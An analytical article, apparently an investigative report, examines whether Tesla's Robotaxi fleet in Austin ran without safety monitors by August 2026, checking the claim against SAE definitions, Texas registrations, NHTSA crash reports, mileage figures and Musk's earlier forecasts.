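A person watching the car live is the hardest case to classify. SAE International describes someone standing outside a car that is parking itself, holding down a button on the key fob and ready to let go if a dog gets in the way. SAE counts that person as a remote driver of a Level 2 feature, because watching for the dog is part of the driving task. The person would still count as a remote driver if they sat in the back seat. By this reasoning, a monitor in a Robotaxi's passenger seat with a finger near "Stop In Lane" was doing much the same job as a remote driver.

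However, the standard lets a Level 4 design keep its label while someone supervises it for testing, and a company could use that exception for a very long time. A practical way to distinguish testing from reliance on the supervisor is to ask whether the company would keep the cars running without one. If it wouldn't, its Level 4 declaration looks doubtful, and its Texas authorization also depends on that declaration.

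Britain's standards body uses a stricter definition. Its current vocabulary, BSI (2023), counts monitoring the road from beyond line of sight as remote driving if the person is ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if the person never intervenes during the trip. The previous version followed SAE's wording.

The British definition excludes staff in a follow car, because they can see the Robotaxi directly. SAE's definition of a remote driver has no such limit, so a stop button in the follow car counts the same as one in an office. If the staff only record how the Robotaxi drives, they have no role in driving it, and their presence does not affect whether it is Level 4.

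### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Robotaxi companies argue that the software is still the driver when it gets remote help, and the definitions mostly support them. SAE's definition of remote assistance applies only to cars already operating without a driver, so using it can't by itself disqualify a car from being called driverless. Interiano compared Aurora's remote staff to dispatchers, who already advise human truck drivers without taking over the driving.

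Aurora also offered a useful test: whether the vehicle stays safe if nobody answers its request. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety, and the truck should respond by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that passes this test needs people to finish some trips but not to stay safe. Tesla makes a similar claim about its design in its letter, but nobody outside the company has been able to check it by leaving a request unanswered.

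The argument against "fully autonomous" is that it suggests independence, which the levels don't measure. SAE International avoids "autonomous" because the word hides whether a car depends on communication with outside parties, and says a system that does should be called cooperative instead. A fleet that rarely needs help has the same Level 4 label as one that needs it on every ride, and the companies keep secret the intervention rates that would distinguish them.

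The objection to "fully autonomous" probably comes too late to change ordinary usage. Waymo calls its service fully autonomous, and Nevada's regulators use "fully autonomous vehicles" in their approvals. Bonk was following common practice in August, and it would be unfair to hold Tesla to a stricter vocabulary than its competitors. The secrecy is a better reason for complaint, because it is reasonable to expect a company that wants credit for its cars' independence to publish how often they need help.

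Most readers in August probably took "fully autonomous" to mean that nobody was watching the cars and that people rarely had to step in. That may well have been true, but an empty front seat doesn't prove it. "No Tesla employee in the car" would have described what the riders saw.

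## Registrations, crash reports and mileage as checks on the claim

Riders could see that no Tesla employee was in the car with them, but most of their observations reached the public through one website. The figures for cars registered with Texas, crashes reported to NHTSA and unsupervised miles driven don't depend on riders or McKanna, but all three come from Tesla. The crash reports deserve more trust than the mileage announcements, because Tesla can be fined for a false crash report and nobody audits the announcements.

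### State registrations

Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas list in early June 2026. By 17 August it had 181, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* (2026), citing Reuters, reported 420 less than three weeks later, including 45 Cybercabs. In October the list included 319 Cybercabs.

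The number of cars on the list is the most that could legally carry paying passengers without a human driver. McKanna's 54 cars in Austin and roughly 30 in Dallas and Houston total about 84, well under the 181 registered in mid-August. In early June the same claim would have failed this check, because Tesla had only 42 cars on the list. Tesla added 139 cars over the summer, which also makes the tracker's sudden jump in August more believable.

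But a registered car may be parked, in another city or out on a test, and Texas doesn't ask whether it carries a monitor. On 4 September, *A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) reported that Robotaxi Tracker had counted just over 200 unsupervised Teslas across six cities in Texas and Florida, about half the number registered in Texas alone. Tesla also drives Cybercabs in places where it offers no rides. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October crash in that city, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis.

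Alvarez reported that in August the tracker listed 190 Teslas in Texas (143 in Austin, 22 in Dallas and 25 in Houston), nine more than the state. Alvarez also noted that the tracker uses Texas registrations as one of its sources, so some of the agreement may be copying, and the close match doesn't show that volunteers had found nearly every car. The nine extra entries were probably cars Tesla had retired or moved, or misread plates.

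### What Tesla has to report to NHTSA

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This applies with or without a safety monitor, so removing the monitors did not change which crashes Tesla had to report.

A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or requires a vehicle to be towed. It must report a less serious crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Another driver can therefore put a small dent in a Robotaxi without the crash appearing in the data. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per day.

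The form has a field for the type of driver or operator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* lists options including a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both, and "None", meaning that nobody was responsible for any part of the driving task.

The remote option covers anyone outside the car who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". Read literally, this would apply to nearly every Robotaxi without a monitor, because Tesla always has staff available to answer requests. The IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, has asked NHTSA to separate people who drive a car remotely from those who only assist it. Until NHTSA does, "Remote" could mean that someone was driving the car or only that someone was available to assist it, and staff may have been able to help even when the entry is "None".

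The narrative, a short description that the company writes itself, often makes it clearer whether a passenger or monitor was aboard. NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the narrative confidential, as Tesla did until May 2026. NHTSA also warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified.

### The Austin reports from April to June

Four Austin crashes from the spring and early summer show the change in Tesla's practice:

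| Month in 2026 | What happened | Who was aboard, according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| April | A pickup rear-ended the Tesla at a red arrow | A safety monitor, no passengers |
| May | A construction truck reversed into the Tesla | No passenger |
| June | An SUV reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot | One passenger |
| June | An SUV changing lanes hit the stopped Tesla | No passengers |

In April, Tesla wrote that the car "had a safety monitor present", according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the filing, *Report 13781-15017* (2026). The site's *Report 13781-15342* (2026) covers the June crash in the parking lot, and its narrative mentions one passenger but no monitor. For the other June crash, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* (2026) lists no passengers and gives the operator type as "None". Alvarez described that car as unsupervised.

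The last of these reports describes a car that was apparently empty. Riders couldn't have supplied this evidence, because a passenger can only check the front seats during a ride, and Tesla could in theory put an employee in the car between rides.

The "None" may mean that Tesla left the operator field blank, since software often displays an empty cell as "None". In July, Electrek wrote that in earlier reports Tesla had either left this field blank or listed someone in the vehicle, except for the Houston crash, which had a remote operator. The fields can also be wrong. Electrek found that Tesla's narrative of the parking lot crash described the car as coming to a stop, while the movement field listed it as backing up.

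### The reports from July to September

When The Verge published McKanna's count on 20 August, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have checked it against August's crash reports, because the most recent crashes in the public data were from June. NHTSA usually publishes data in the middle of the month, covering reports it received up to the middle of the previous month. If a Robotaxi scraped a fence on 10 August, Tesla had until 15 September to report it, and the public would have seen the report in mid-October.

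Motorhead counted three driverless Tesla crashes in July, nine in August and six in September, but did not divide them by city. Austin had half of the six driverless crashes in May and June and nearly three-quarters of the cars the tracker listed in August. If its share of August's crashes was between those two figures, it had between four and seven of the nine. The August reports therefore almost certainly include Austin cars without monitors. This agrees with McKanna, but there was already little doubt about it.

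The crash reports are weaker evidence about whether any monitors were left. If cars with monitors crashed as often per ride as cars without them, the formula used for the ride log gives a limit of about 28%. Nine crashes without a monitor would rule out, at the 95% level, only a fleet with monitors on more than that share of its rides. The true limit is higher, because monitors presumably prevented some crashes and the nine come from several cities. The ride log is a more sensitive test, even with its biases.

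One crash might also contradict the claim. Motorhead counted 19 crashes with a monitor aboard since July 2025, but Tesla's 17 crashes through March and the April crash make only 18. The remaining crash could be an old one that Tesla reported late, or it could have happened after April. If it happened in Austin during McKanna's two weeks, the literal claim about the whole fleet was false, though the looser one could still be true.

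The August figures may still change, because Tesla may report some crashes late. Condon wrote in September that federal regulators were investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

### Checking the fleet size against Tesla's mileage

On 22 July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the Cybercab launch on 3 September, he put the total at one million. TechRadar gave the increase as 620,000 miles in six weeks and calculated that Tesla was adding about 148,000 miles a week, but those figures give a weekly average of about 103,000.

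The mileage rose by 620,000 miles in 43 days, or about 14,400 miles a day. If Tesla had only the 28 unsupervised cars that the tracker showed before McKanna's revision, each would have averaged about 515 miles a day. With 84 cars, each would have averaged about 170. This calculation is new, since neither Tesla nor the news reports compared the mileage with the tracker's fleet counts.

City driving might average 20 mph including stops, and Electrek noted in July that Tesla didn't yet use higher-speed routes without supervision in the car. At 20 mph, driving 515 miles takes almost 26 hours. Even at 30 mph it takes about 17 hours, and every car would have had to do this every day for six weeks, on top of charging, cleaning and waiting for passengers. Driving 170 miles at 20 mph takes eight and a half hours, so the mileage fits the larger fleet much better.

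Tesla's earlier mileage also fits 84 cars much better than 28. From 22 January to 22 July, its cars averaged about 2,100 unsupervised miles a day. The tracker's counts for that period varied a lot, but 15 active cars is a reasonable average, which gives 140 miles per car. At that rate, 14,400 miles a day would take about 103 cars. This estimate is rough because the early counts may have been too low.

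There are several ways the check could mislead:

- **An earlier cut-off.** Tesla announced the 380,000 miles with its second-quarter results, so the figure may have run only to 30 June. The increase would then cover 65 days instead of 43.
- **Cybercab testing.** Tesla may have counted Cybercabs that it was testing before the launch. If all 45 registered Cybercabs drove 170 miles a day, they would account for 7,650 of the daily miles.
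- **Trips without passengers.** Driving to a pickup takes time and battery just as a paid ride does, so these trips don't make 515 miles a day any easier. But Tesla could also have been testing other Model Ys that never carried the public. TechRadar noted that Tesla hadn't specified whether the million miles included testing.
- **Other cities.** Tesla's mileage covers every city. So do the 28 cars, and the 84 include Dallas and Houston. Florida would add only a few more, since the tracker listed six Teslas there in mid-August.

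The first two make the most difference to the numbers:

| Assumption | Miles a day left for the other cars | Per car with 28 cars | Per car with 84 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's dates are exact | 14,400 | 515 | 172 |
| The first total ended on 30 June | 9,500 | 341 | 114 |
| 45 Cybercabs drove 170 miles a day each | 6,800 | 242 | 81 |
| Both | 1,900 | 67 | 22 |

An earlier cut-off alone doesn't make the smaller fleet plausible, because each car would still have had to drive 341 miles a day, which takes 17 hours at 20 mph. Heavy Cybercab testing could, because at 242 miles a day, 28 cars would have been very busy but not impossibly so. With both adjustments, the larger fleet would have been oddly idle. But the Cybercab explanation requires every registered Cybercab to have driven long days, unsupervised, for the whole period. In the test that Curry described around the start of July,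 someone from Tesla appeared to be riding along. The total probably includes a few Cybercab miles, but they seem unlikely to make up half of it.

So Tesla probably had far more than 28 cars running without monitors by late August. This supports McKanna's revision, but it does not show that all the monitors were gone. Unsupervised mileage excludes rides with a monitor, so Tesla could have run another 20 cars with monitors in Austin without changing the total.

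The same method shows that the tracker undercounted active cars in September. Motorhead put Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly two million by the end of that month, which would mean about 37,000 miles a day after the Cybercab launch. The tracker showed eight active cars in Austin on 22 September. Even if Austin accounted for only half of the mileage, each of those cars would have had to drive about 2,300 miles a day. With two hundred cars across all cities, each would have had to drive about 185 miles a day.

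### "Zero notable incidents" and ten million miles

No one can check Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 miles, because Tesla didn't define "notable". Its cars had certainly been in crashes, though. Motorhead's monthly counts show six driverless crashes in May and June, including the one in Houston with a remote operator.

NHTSA's five-day category is a reasonable outside definition of a notable crash, and by that standard the number wasn't zero. The June crash in the Austin parking lot was in this category because the Tesla needed a tow. Tesla could fairly exclude it on the grounds that the SUV reversed into its car if the claim is about fault, but then Tesla should have said so. Whichever definition Tesla meant, the claim is about safety and isn't evidence of who was in the car.

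On 2 December, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised rides or testing before paid service began. The change to "autonomous" matters because Tesla has also used that word for rides with a monitor. Tesla also had about 657 cars with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in August, according to Alvarez, and they could have contributed millions of miles.

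If all 10 million miles were unsupervised, Tesla would have driven about eight million of them in the 63 days after September, or 127,000 a day. Kothari gave the tracker's fleet count as more than 1,300 vehicles, so this isn't impossible. But without knowing what Tesla included, it would be a mistake to treat the 10 million as a continuation of the earlier totals.

### The Cybercab

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard the ones that entered public service on 3 September can drive. This makes part of the August question much simpler, because outsiders can confirm it by looking at the car. With a Model Y, they have to find out whether an employee is sitting within reach of the controls.

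Even this doesn't rule out every form of supervision. Tesla could put an employee in one of the two seats with a way to stop the car, although that would leave room for only one passenger. Tesla also still has its remote desk, and Motorhead's newsletter includes a video that it describes as showing an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab teleoperator.

The Cybercab is also not evidence about the Model Ys, which made up the fleet in August. In its article on the launch, TechRadar wrote that ordinary Robotaxis "often still operate with safety monitors behind the wheel". That would directly contradict McKanna if it described Austin, but it is too vague to outweigh 170 logged rides. TechRadar gave no source or city, and the statement was true of the Bay Area, where Tesla ran far more cars than in Austin.

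Cybercabs also complicate the later crash figures. They had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The Turkish site Webtekno reported in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* ("The First Two Months Didn't Go So Well for Tesla's Robotaxis") that four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. A Cybercab in a crash report may therefore have had an employee aboard, even though the public version can't be driven from inside. NHTSA published the data on 16 November, according to AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), so the usual delay still applied.

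### NHTSA's response to the launch

A day after the Cybercab launch, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and "evaluating the situation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Its concern was the vehicle more than the software. Federal safety standards generally require a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, all of which the Cybercab lacks. A company can apply for an exemption for a limited number of vehicles, but Tesla hadn't announced one. Tesla seemed to be relying on self-certification, which the regulator checks only afterwards.

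NHTSA's evaluation therefore doesn't test whether anyone was supervising the cars. A finding that the Cybercab broke the rules on mirrors wouldn't make the August claim about Model Ys less likely to be true, and if NHTSA approved the design, that wouldn't show how often remote staff intervene.

By 22 October, Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) called the federal scrutiny a probe in its headline. Tesla's engineering chief said the company hoped to start selling the Cybercab to the public by the end of the year. The scrutiny had not taken the car off the road by early December, when, according to Kothari, it was operating in Austin and Dallas and Tesla planned to start service in Miami on 10 December.

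## What Tesla said about removing safety monitors, and what followed

Tesla was forecasting rides with no employee aboard before it had a ride-hailing service. In the August article, Bonk recalled one forecast that "the entire fleet" would lose its safety drivers by the end of 2025, and added, "Better late than never?" But Musk's wording changed from month to month, and some of his forecasts were much more modest.

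### Four claims about the monitors

Headlines about Tesla's progress tended to run together four claims:

- Some rides have no monitor. A single car is enough to make this true.
- The whole service area is open to rides without a monitor. A handful of cars is enough, as long as Tesla lets them go everywhere.
- No car has a monitor. McKanna's log supports this claim for Austin.
- The cars get no human help at all, including from a remote desk.

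Suppose Tesla had 50 cars in Austin, and five of them had no monitor and could drive anywhere in the service area, but the other 45 still had an employee aboard. If Tesla used all the cars equally, a customer would have a one in ten chance of getting a car without a monitor.

### The plan for June 2025

On an earnings call on 29 January 2025, Musk said he was confident that Tesla could start "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). He called it an "initial launch" and did not say how many cars there would be. A service that opens with no one in the car has no monitors, so his promise applied to every car at launch. Fortune wrote before the opening that Musk had insisted since January that there would be no safety drivers.

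Shortly before the launch, Musk gave the date as "tentatively June 22" and wrote, "We are being super paranoid about safety, so the date could shift." *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* (Hetzner, 2025) quoted the post on 11 June. Musk cited safety as a reason Tesla might delay the launch, not as a reason to use monitors. Tesla kept the date and put a monitor in every car.

Nobody sat in the driver's seat at first, so Tesla could argue that it had kept its promise of no safety drivers, but not its promise of "no one in the car". Futurism's *The Robo Warrior* called the monitors' presence at the launch "a huge embarrassment" for Musk. That is a bit one-sided, because he did open a service in the month he had named. Mathews reported that this was far sooner than analysts and industry insiders had thought realistic.

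### The forecast for the end of 2025

In early September 2025, a customer wrote on X that their first Robotaxi had a safety driver behind the wheel. Musk replied that the driver was there only for the first few months "to be extra safe", and added, "Should be no safety driver by end of year." Tesla North interpreted this as including the safety monitors (*Tesla Robotaxis to Lose Safety Drivers by End of 2025, Says Musk*, 2025).

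Musk's reply is the most likely source of Bonk's "entire fleet", because he did not limit it to some of the cars or to Austin. Tesla was also giving rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its cars still had safety drivers in August 2026. If Musk meant those cars too, his forecast was still unmet when Bonk wrote "better late than never".

Musk's promise can also be read much more narrowly. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says Tesla will take Safety Drivers out of Robotaxi* distinguished safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel, from safety monitors, who sit in the passenger seat. If Musk was using the words that way, his promise meant almost no change for Austin, where the driver's seat was already empty except on highway trips.

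Musk and Elluswamy ruled out that reading on the earnings call of 22 October 2025. According to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Elluswamy said that Tesla was on track to "remove the person from inside the car altogether, starting with Austin". Musk gave the date but described the area in three ways within one answer. He first said that "at least large parts of Austin" would have no safety drivers by the end of the year, then changed this to "at least parts of Austin" in the next sentence. A few sentences later, he said he expected no safety drivers "in the car in Austin within a few months", without limiting this to parts of the city.

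A reporter could therefore take either a modest or an ambitious forecast from the same answer. Engadget's *Tesla's profits plunge despite record revenue and deliveries* (2025) reported the modest one, that Tesla would start with "some parts of Austin". Ten months later, Bonk wrote on the same site that Musk's promise had covered the entire fleet. In December 2025, CleanTechnica's *Tesla To Reach Huge Robotaxi Milestone Just In Time, Elon Musk Says* (2025) summarized Musk's forecasts as covering "some robotaxis". That summary is too generous because it omits the September reply.

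Elluswamy told investors that the Austin cars had driven more than a quarter of a million miles without anyone in the driver's seat. The Motley Fool called these "unsupervised miles" in the takeaways listed with its transcript, although every public ride in Austin still had a monitor aboard.

### The December 2025 tests

At the annual shareholder meeting in November, Musk said unsupervised driving was "a few months away". In the second week of December, he called it "pretty much solved" and said Austin would have Robotaxis without monitors in about three weeks, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Unsupervised Robotaxi Testing in Austin*. That timeline would have just met the year-end deadline.

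On 14 December, a video on X showed a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody visible inside. Observers also saw a second empty car with a different plate. Musk confirmed that "testing is underway with no occupants in the car", and Elluswamy wrote, "And so it begins!" Tesla added on X that the fleet would "wake up via over-the-air software update".

The cars in these tests carried no passengers, so the tests did not make any of the four claims true for the public. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025) nevertheless said that the tests "deliver on an earlier promise" to remove the monitors from the fleet by the end of 2025. Observers had seen only two empty cars, and Futurism put the number of Robotaxis in operation at around 30. A week later, Tesla North mistook what was apparently an employee test for a public ride.

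Musk tried the service on 21 December. He wrote on X that he had ridden all around Austin with "no safety monitor in the car and me sitting in the passenger seat", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Driverless Tesla Robotaxi Drove Him Around Austin* (2025). Monitors usually sat in that seat, so someone on the sidewalk could have mistaken him for one. The ride may well have gone as he described, but it was a test by Tesla's chief executive, not a service open to the public.

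Public rides without a monitor had still not begun on 31 December, so Tesla missed the deadline under every reading of the forecast.

### The announcement of 22 January 2026

Elluswamy announced the first public rides without monitors. According to Reid, he wrote that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" in a larger fleet that still had monitors, and that "the ratio will increase over time". He claimed only that some rides had no monitor, and he gave no date for removing the remaining monitors.

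Moss took 54 rides in the first week and never got a car without a safety monitor, which is consistent with "a few". At least some of the cars without monitors had a follow car at first.

In October, Musk had forecast "no safety drivers at all" in parts of Austin, which would mean that customers there always got a car without a monitor. Tesla instead sent out a few such cars alongside cars with monitors, so a customer on any street might get either kind. The forecast came true in January only if it meant that some cars somewhere in Austin would have no monitor.

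Much of the coverage left out Elluswamy's qualification, given on the day of the January announcement, that only a few cars were running without monitors. BGR's headline said that Tesla's Robotaxis "no longer have safety drivers" in one US city. In August, The Verge wrote that seven months had passed since Musk announced that "Tesla Robotaxis in Austin were operating without human safety monitors", and Bonk repeated this. Neither mentioned the qualification, so a reader could conclude that Tesla had falsely claimed in January to have removed all the monitors, then removed them in August.

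John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, had dismissed the service because it needed a safety driver, saying, "Please let me know when Tesla launches a robotaxi. I'm still waiting." By that standard, Tesla launched one on 22 January, though only in a few cars.

### The whole of Austin in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi account wrote on X, "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area." Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) quoted the post accurately, but its headline could suggest that unsupervised rides were new to the city, or that all of Tesla's cars there now ran unsupervised. Unsupervised rides had been available in part of Austin since January.

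Tesla said in its post that cars without monitors could now serve the whole area in which it offered rides. Until then, they had served only part of it. Tesla could make this change without removing the monitor from any other car.

The share of cars without a monitor was uncertain. Reuters cited a presentation by Austin officials that put Tesla's fleet in the city at roughly 50 cars. A week earlier, Robotaxi Tracker had counted about 20 active unsupervised cars across Texas, 14 of them in Austin. Together, these counts would mean that 28% of the Austin cars ran without a monitor. But a few days after the post, 22 of the 25 cars in the tracker's log, or 88%, had no monitor. Many of the 50 cars may have been parked, and the tracker missed others, so the true share of rides was probably between the two figures.

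Expanding the service area can even make a ride without a monitor harder to get. If cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one grows with the square root of the area per car, so doubling the area without adding cars would put the nearest one about 41% farther away. Reuters noted that customers in Austin already sometimes waited more than 30 minutes. People in distant suburbs gained a new option, but the car that someone downtown used to get may now have been 15 miles away.

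Monitored rides continued after the post. According to McKanna, they stopped around the start of August, so for about two months some cars still had a monitor even though the whole area was open to unsupervised rides.

Tesla expanded to other cities before it finished removing safety monitors in Austin. It announced its service in Dallas and Houston in April, and by the end of that month the tracker listed six unsupervised cars outside Austin. The Next Web reported that Tesla dropped the monitor in Miami in July, when some Austin cars apparently still had one.

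### Whether Tesla confirmed the end of monitored rides

Tesla appears never to have said publicly that monitored rides in Austin had ended. It announced the tests, the first public rides and the larger area within about a day of each, but the August news came from McKanna.

Tesla's later announcements were about mileage rather than the monitors. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, took the million unsupervised miles that Tesla announced at the Cybercab launch as a sign that it was quickly deploying more cars without monitors. In October, Tesla reported a total of nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometers, or about two million miles, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* ("Tesla Speeds Up Its Break With the 'Old Story', and Musk Responds on 'FSD Entering China'"). Both totals could be correct whether or not a few Austin cars still had an employee aboard.

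Tesla often announces milestones, so it is a little odd that it didn't announce this one. Perhaps a few monitored rides were still taking place, or Tesla wanted to be free to put monitors back without explaining a reversal. An announcement would also have fit poorly with its letter to Senator Markey, which described the service as fully autonomous from its first day. Or Tesla may simply have preferred to talk about the Cybercab launch, which was two weeks away. Its silence is a small reason to doubt that every car ran without a monitor, but it barely weakens the case that monitors had become rare.

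### How late Tesla was

The length of the delay depends on which claim it is measured from. The table uses 6 August 2026, two weeks before The Verge's story, which is approximately when the last Austin monitors left if McKanna was right.

| Statement | Claim it made | Due | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: a launch with "no one in the car" | No car has a monitor | June 2025 | About 6 August 2026 | 13 months |
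| September 2025: "no safety driver by end of year" | No car has a monitor | End of 2025 | About 6 August 2026 in Austin; still untrue in the Bay Area | 7 months or more |
| October 2025: none in "at least parts of Austin" | Some rides have no monitor, on the loosest reading | End of 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 3 weeks |
| December 2025: no monitors in about three weeks | Some rides have no monitor, on the loosest reading | About the end of 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 3 weeks |
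| January 2026: "a few unsupervised vehicles" | Some rides have no monitor | Same day | 22 January 2026 | None |
| June 2026: "the entire Austin Metro area" | The whole area is open to such rides | Same day | 3 June 2026, by Tesla's account | None |

The first public rides without a monitor came 22 days later than the end-of-2025 forecast. The whole Austin fleet was between seven and eight months late, depending on whether the delay is counted to the start of McKanna's fortnight or to the day of the report. The fleet's delay was somewhat shorter if stale labels hid some earlier removals.

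Musk's first wording, in October, was "large parts of Austin", and it is harder to say when that came true. The area open to unsupervised rides grew between January and June, so the prediction in this form was fulfilled between three weeks and five months late, depending on how much of the city counts as a large part.

None of these statements included a promise that the cars would run without human help, and Tesla's letter to Markey openly described its remote staff. The claim that the cars had no human help came from headlines with phrases such as "fully driverless" and from readers who took "unsupervised" to mean that nobody was involved.

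### The case for removing monitors slowly

On the October call, Musk said Tesla would put a safety driver or "safety occupant" in its cars in each new city, even if regulators didn't require it, because a city might have some peculiarity, such as a very difficult intersection, that the software had never encountered. He expected to need them for about three months per city. In his view, one bad trip in 10,000 would be enough to cause trouble. He said even one accident would be front-page news worldwide, so Tesla aimed to be "actually paranoid about deployment".

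To be 95% confident of meeting his figure, with fewer than one trip in 10,000 going wrong, Tesla would need about 30,000 trips in a row without a failure, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 5%. By the October call, the Austin cars had driven just over 250,000 miles in four months. If we guess that an average trip took ten miles, including the drive to the pickup, that was about 25,000 trips. At the same pace, they would have made about 19,000 trips in three months. If one trip in 10,000 did go wrong, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing no failures in 19,000 trips.

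So Tesla had good reason, by Musk's own standard, to keep the monitors in Austin past September. Several of the cars had also hit or scraped something while driving themselves. Tesla updated its software often, which made earlier trips a less reliable guide to how the cars would drive.

Starting with a few unsupervised cars makes sense for the same reason. It puts few passengers at risk, but Tesla learns very little about rare faults that way. If a fault appears once in 10,000 trips and each car gives five rides a day, five cars would run into it about once every 400 days, and 54 cars about once every 37 days. At some point the company has to either rely on what it learned from monitored rides or accept more risk.

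Tesla did not follow the three-month rule consistently. It took seven months to offer the first public rides without a monitor in Austin, but had some unsupervised cars in Dallas and Houston within weeks of the announcement there. Tesla may have concluded that the lessons from Austin carried over, although Musk had argued for monitors in each new city on the grounds that they might not.

### The charge of overstatement

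Caution explains why Tesla took its time, but not why Musk kept announcing dates that left so little room for it. He had already said in January 2025 that a single accident would make headlines, on the same call in which he promised a June launch with no one in the car.

Musk's forecasts about removing monitors were all too optimistic. In January 2025 he said Tesla would offer rides with nobody else in the car in about five months, and it took almost twelve. In December he said three weeks, and it took about six. If his errors were random, he would sometimes have been too pessimistic. Doubling his estimates would have made them more accurate. The pattern does not show that he was dishonest, since he may believe his own dates.

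Critics have a stronger case on the size of the fleet than on the first rides without a monitor, which were only three weeks late. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that Musk told investors in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year. Three months later he predicted "500 or more" cars in the Austin area alone by the same date. On 9 June 2026, Tesla's whole driverless fleet was 59 cars across three Texas cities.

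In September, Lambert described the service as "fifteen months of promises, and no net growth", comparing the eight cars active on the tracker that week with the number at the 2025 opening. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the weekly count depends heavily on how many riders log their trips, and because all the cars had a monitor at the opening, while by September most or all of the Austin cars apparently had none.

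Tesla benefited from the forecasts even when it missed them. Futurism, citing Reuters, reported that Tesla's shares rose by as much as 5% after Musk confirmed the December tests, and suggested that he was "throwing a bone" to fans and investors. The announcement was more than that, since the tests were real and public rides followed within six weeks. But investors had only two empty cars as evidence of the future fleet they were paying for.

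Tesla's announcements about monitors were generally more accurate than Musk's forecasts, and the January and June posts, taken literally, described the situation in Austin fairly well. In January, Elluswamy said that "a few" cars were running without monitors, which was accurate. The June post claimed unsupervised operation across the whole service area, but not for the whole fleet.
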